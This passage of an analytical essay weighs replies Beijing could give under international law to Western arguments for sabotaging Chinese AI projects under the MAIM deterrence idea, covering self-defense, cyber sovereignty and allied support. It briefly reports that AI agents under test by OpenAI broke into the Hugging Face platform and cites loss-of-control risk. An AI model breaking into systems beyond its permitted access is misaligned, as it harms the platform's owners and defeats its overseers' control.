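Guancha's point about civilian infrastructure would become legally relevant once fighting began. Washington would have to show that the data center made an effective contribution to military action. China has spent years encouraging its civilian technology companies to work with the PLA, which would make it harder to believe that the site was purely civilian. Beijing would need to open some of its records to prove that the site served hospitals and shops, and secrecy might prevent that.

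### Premises and replies

The table pairs the main Western arguments with replies Beijing could make. Each reply is an inference unless it appears in an earlier Chinese statement.

| Western premise | Beijing's likely reply | Precedent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's superintelligence would threaten American survival, so stopping it is self-defense | Research is not an attack, and the threat does not exist yet | The Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 | Qi accepts that AI could endanger nuclear forces |
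| Waiting would mean missing the last chance to act | Talks have not failed | Fu's speeches on Iran in 2025 and 2026 | Beijing might be using the talks to gain time |
| Sabotage without physical damage breaks no rule | Entering the network already violates sovereignty | China's 2021 position; France and the African Union hold similar views | China's own intrusions break the same rule |
| Slowing a project is not coercion | MAIM is meant to change China's policy | The Nicaragua judgment protects a state's choice of economic and political system | Lin called social media posts "coercion", which cheapens the word |
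| Sabotage is a countermeasure to Volt Typhoon | China did not do it, and ending an AI program would not repair it | The UN articles on state responsibility | Few Western governments believe the denial |
| The world faces a loss of control over AI | American companies create the same danger, and talks are available | The World Court rejected Hungary's plea over the Danube dam | Zeng's warning to the Security Council |

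The first reply is the strongest, partly because Western writers have conceded so much of it. Corn and Jensen think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development could justify self-defense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the response to a bid for AI dominance as "preventive sabotage", and "preventive" is lawyers' term for the kind of force that is hardest to justify. In their later defense of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja write that states would sabotage projects they "perceived as imminent threats to their survival", so the justification would depend largely on the attacker's perception. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is hard to observe. If American analysts can't see how close a Chinese project is, they can hardly prove that an attack is imminent.

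Chinese writers already use such material, as Guancha did with Hartung. It is effective because it comes from the other side, but scholars and think tanks do not bind a government, and Beijing would have to leave out the parts it disliked. If a Chinese diplomat quoted Corn and Jensen, an American spokesman could reply with their conclusion that international law may permit carefully designed cyber operations against China's AI data.

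Beijing could also answer the loss-of-control argument by pointing to an American case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the risk of runaway AI excuses sabotage, China could claim an excuse to sabotage OpenAI. MAIM has always applied to both countries, and Delaney begins his restatement with what China would expect. This reply exposes the double standard, but it also accepts the premise that a dangerous AI project may be another country's legitimate concern. Beijing would be safer using it to embarrass Washington than adopting it as its own position.

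### The test of China's own record

The best Western rejoinders would cite China's own conduct. China rejected a binding ruling against it in the South China Sea arbitration, arguing that no state has to accept a procedure it did not choose. Washington could use the same argument to dismiss an advisory opinion, and its position would be easier to defend because advisory opinions are non-binding.

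China's own statutes allow something like preventive force. The Coast Guard Law allows the coast guard to use weapons before an encroachment has happened, and the Anti-Secession Law allows force once peaceful options have run out, regardless of what Taiwan has done. An American lawyer could compare these provisions with the "last window" argument that China rejected in Iran's case. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is an internal affair and that the coast guard is policing Chinese waters. Beijing sees this as a real difference between the cases, but the answer would persuade only governments that accept China's claims to Taiwan and those waters.

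Volt Typhoon complicates Beijing's argument about cyberspace. If unauthorized entry violates sovereignty, those intrusions violated American sovereignty, and hidden access to power and water systems looks more threatening than a halted training run. Beijing can keep denying responsibility, but after the reported exchange in Geneva, American officials would quickly publish whatever evidence they had. Beijing could more honestly argue that one breach excuses another only if the strict conditions for countermeasures are met. That argument is sound, but Beijing cannot make it with much force while it denies the first breach.

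China also describes AI differently when it accuses others. Peng compared AGI to the internet, but in March 2026 the Defence Ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that American military use of AI could one day produce the dystopia of *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026). The Chinese army's newspaper has published an article on how AGI would change war. Beijing can reconcile these statements by saying that AI is a general technology with dangerous military uses. It would then have to explain why foreigners should assume the uses inside a closed Chinese data center are harmless.

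None of these replies makes sabotage lawful. An accuser's hypocrisy is no defence in international law, and the UN Charter protects states with poor records as much as it protects others. But the accuser's record does affect how many people will take China's side when the facts are disputed.

### Whom Beijing could persuade

Beijing would most easily win over governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Many already share its view of sovereignty in cyberspace or its complaints about American technology controls, and most would risk little by voting for a General Assembly resolution condemning sabotage. Their votes could embarrass Washington but would not restrict its forces.

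American allies matter more, because the United States may need their bases, intelligence or networks. Government lawyers in Japan, Australia and several European countries must decide whether helping would be lawful, as Spain's and Britain's did over Iran. A Chinese diplomat would probably not persuade these lawyers directly. They would judge a missile strike for themselves under the UN Charter, and China would do best to avoid any retaliation that gave them a reason to change their minds. But a secret cyber operation launched from American soil might not need any ally's permission.

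Legal threats from Beijing could also lead an American cloud or software firm to refuse to let an intelligence agency use its products, particularly if the firm earned a lot in China. This would be legal deterrence in the PLA's sense, but aimed at suppliers rather than generals. It might make some methods of sabotage harder to arrange, though an agency can also exploit a company's software without the company's knowledge.

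Inside the United States, China's arguments would be most persuasive coming from Americans. Members of Congress who opposed an attack would be far more likely to quote Hartung, or Corn and Jensen, than China's Foreign Ministry. A visible Chinese campaign could even hurt them by making opposition look disloyal. The Chinese public would need little persuading, but the arguments could limit the leadership's options at home, since a government that has called an operation an act of aggression for weeks may find it difficult to do nothing.

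Whether any of this would stop an attack depends on why Washington was considering one. If American leaders saw sabotage as one of several ways to keep a lead, the prospect of losing allied support and putting companies at risk might dissuade them. If they believed that a Chinese project was months from ending American independence, legal objections would probably not stop them, and fear of Chinese retaliation would be the stronger restraint. In cases between these two, the law would more likely change the method, pushing Washington away from missiles and toward a covert operation that it never admitted. Beijing would then again have to prove who had done it.
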